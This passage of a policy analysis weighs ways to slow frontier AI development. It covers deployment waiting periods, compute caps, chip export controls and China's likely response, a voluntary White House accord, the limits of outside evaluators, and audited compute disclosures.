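| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for capability research | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |
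| Cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is an experiment, but the table assumes developers would keep it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Waiting periods add up because each new model starts to help with research later. A cap also reduces the number of experiments, whereas postponing a pretraining run does not. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly prefer caps but would ideally combine them with waiting periods, because a cap slows progress immediately and waiting periods matter more later.

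A limit on chip supply would work more like the cap, because companies would have fewer chips for every kind of research. The small effect of Anthropic's delay is therefore weak evidence against chip limits. But all these estimates come from one nonprofit, which wants to postpone superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Dean and Larsen think that even a year's delay probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a longer-lasting policy.

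### Whether China would race harder or negotiate

Chip controls could make Chinese leaders race harder if they believed the United States meant to keep China permanently behind. But China can't speed up much without more chips. If its developers doubled their research compute by diverting chips used to serve customers, they would get about three and a half months closer to the frontier, and they could do this only about once.

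China could also pool its chips. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one, but several competing companies share the American total. By Epoch AI's estimates, all of China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, slightly more than OpenAI's 1.7 million. A single national project that took every chip in the country could therefore match the largest American developer. It would have to link scattered data centres and leave other Chinese users without AI chips, but a government that felt threatened might do this anyway.

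On the other hand, a country that expects to lose a race has a good reason to agree to slow it down. Salib argues that controls give China that reason only if it believes a deal would ease them. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow an American slowdown even without a deal, because China also wants AI development to be safe.

Controls may matter more for how far the United States can slow down alone without falling behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. It could then give up almost half its research speed and still keep pace. Parrack adds that a steadier pace might delay progress little anyway, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

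This advantage disappears if China can steal the models. Parrack and the AI Futures Project both argue that developers who slowed down to improve their security might end up with a longer lead than if they had raced. One stated purpose of Anthropic's delay is to protect against theft, so that time could be useful even if it solved no alignment problem.

The events of September 2026 give some support to both views of how controls affect cooperation. American chip controls didn't prevent modest cooperation. President Trump met President Xi while the controls were in force and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The White House also announced the hotline for reporting incidents.

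But Trump then said the United States wasn't going to be "putting on brakes". He told reporters that others wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", and that he intended to keep the lead. He treated the lead as a reason not to slow down, whereas supporters of export controls hope that a long lead will make the United States more willing to do so.

A hotline also can't show whether either country has slowed down. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends using the talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Doing that work now would let the two governments agree on a slowdown more quickly if they ever wanted one.

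### Who would make companies use the time

A limit on chips doesn't oblige anyone to do safety work. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 2026, encourages the industry to take steps such as giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has begun to do this. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without penalty. Trump's remarks make it unlikely that he will soon turn it into a requirement to slow down.

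Karpf doubts that evaluators can restrain a company without government backing. Bank supervisors have influence because the law requires banks to admit them and regulators can impose heavy fines. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees around them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

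METR's visit to Anthropic supports part of this criticism, since Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from the published report. The public still learned that Anthropic's progress had sped up, so evaluators can provide useful information even when they can't make a company change its plans.

Outsiders can't currently tell how much Anthropic is giving up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have used its chips for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

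The audited compute reports that Dean and Larsen propose would be a better check. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every plan for slowing AI needs them, including plans that don't mention compute. Without them, a company could do the forbidden work on chips nobody was watching.

To make sure some of the time goes to safety, the AI Futures Project would reserve part of each company's compute, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, for research that the company has to publish. A company that used this share for capability research would be giving the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their newest models.

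For now, Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin training. Amodei says the company will wait longer if they aren't. It has just sold $81 billion of shares in the largest stock market debut on record, so a longer delay could also cost its new shareholders money.
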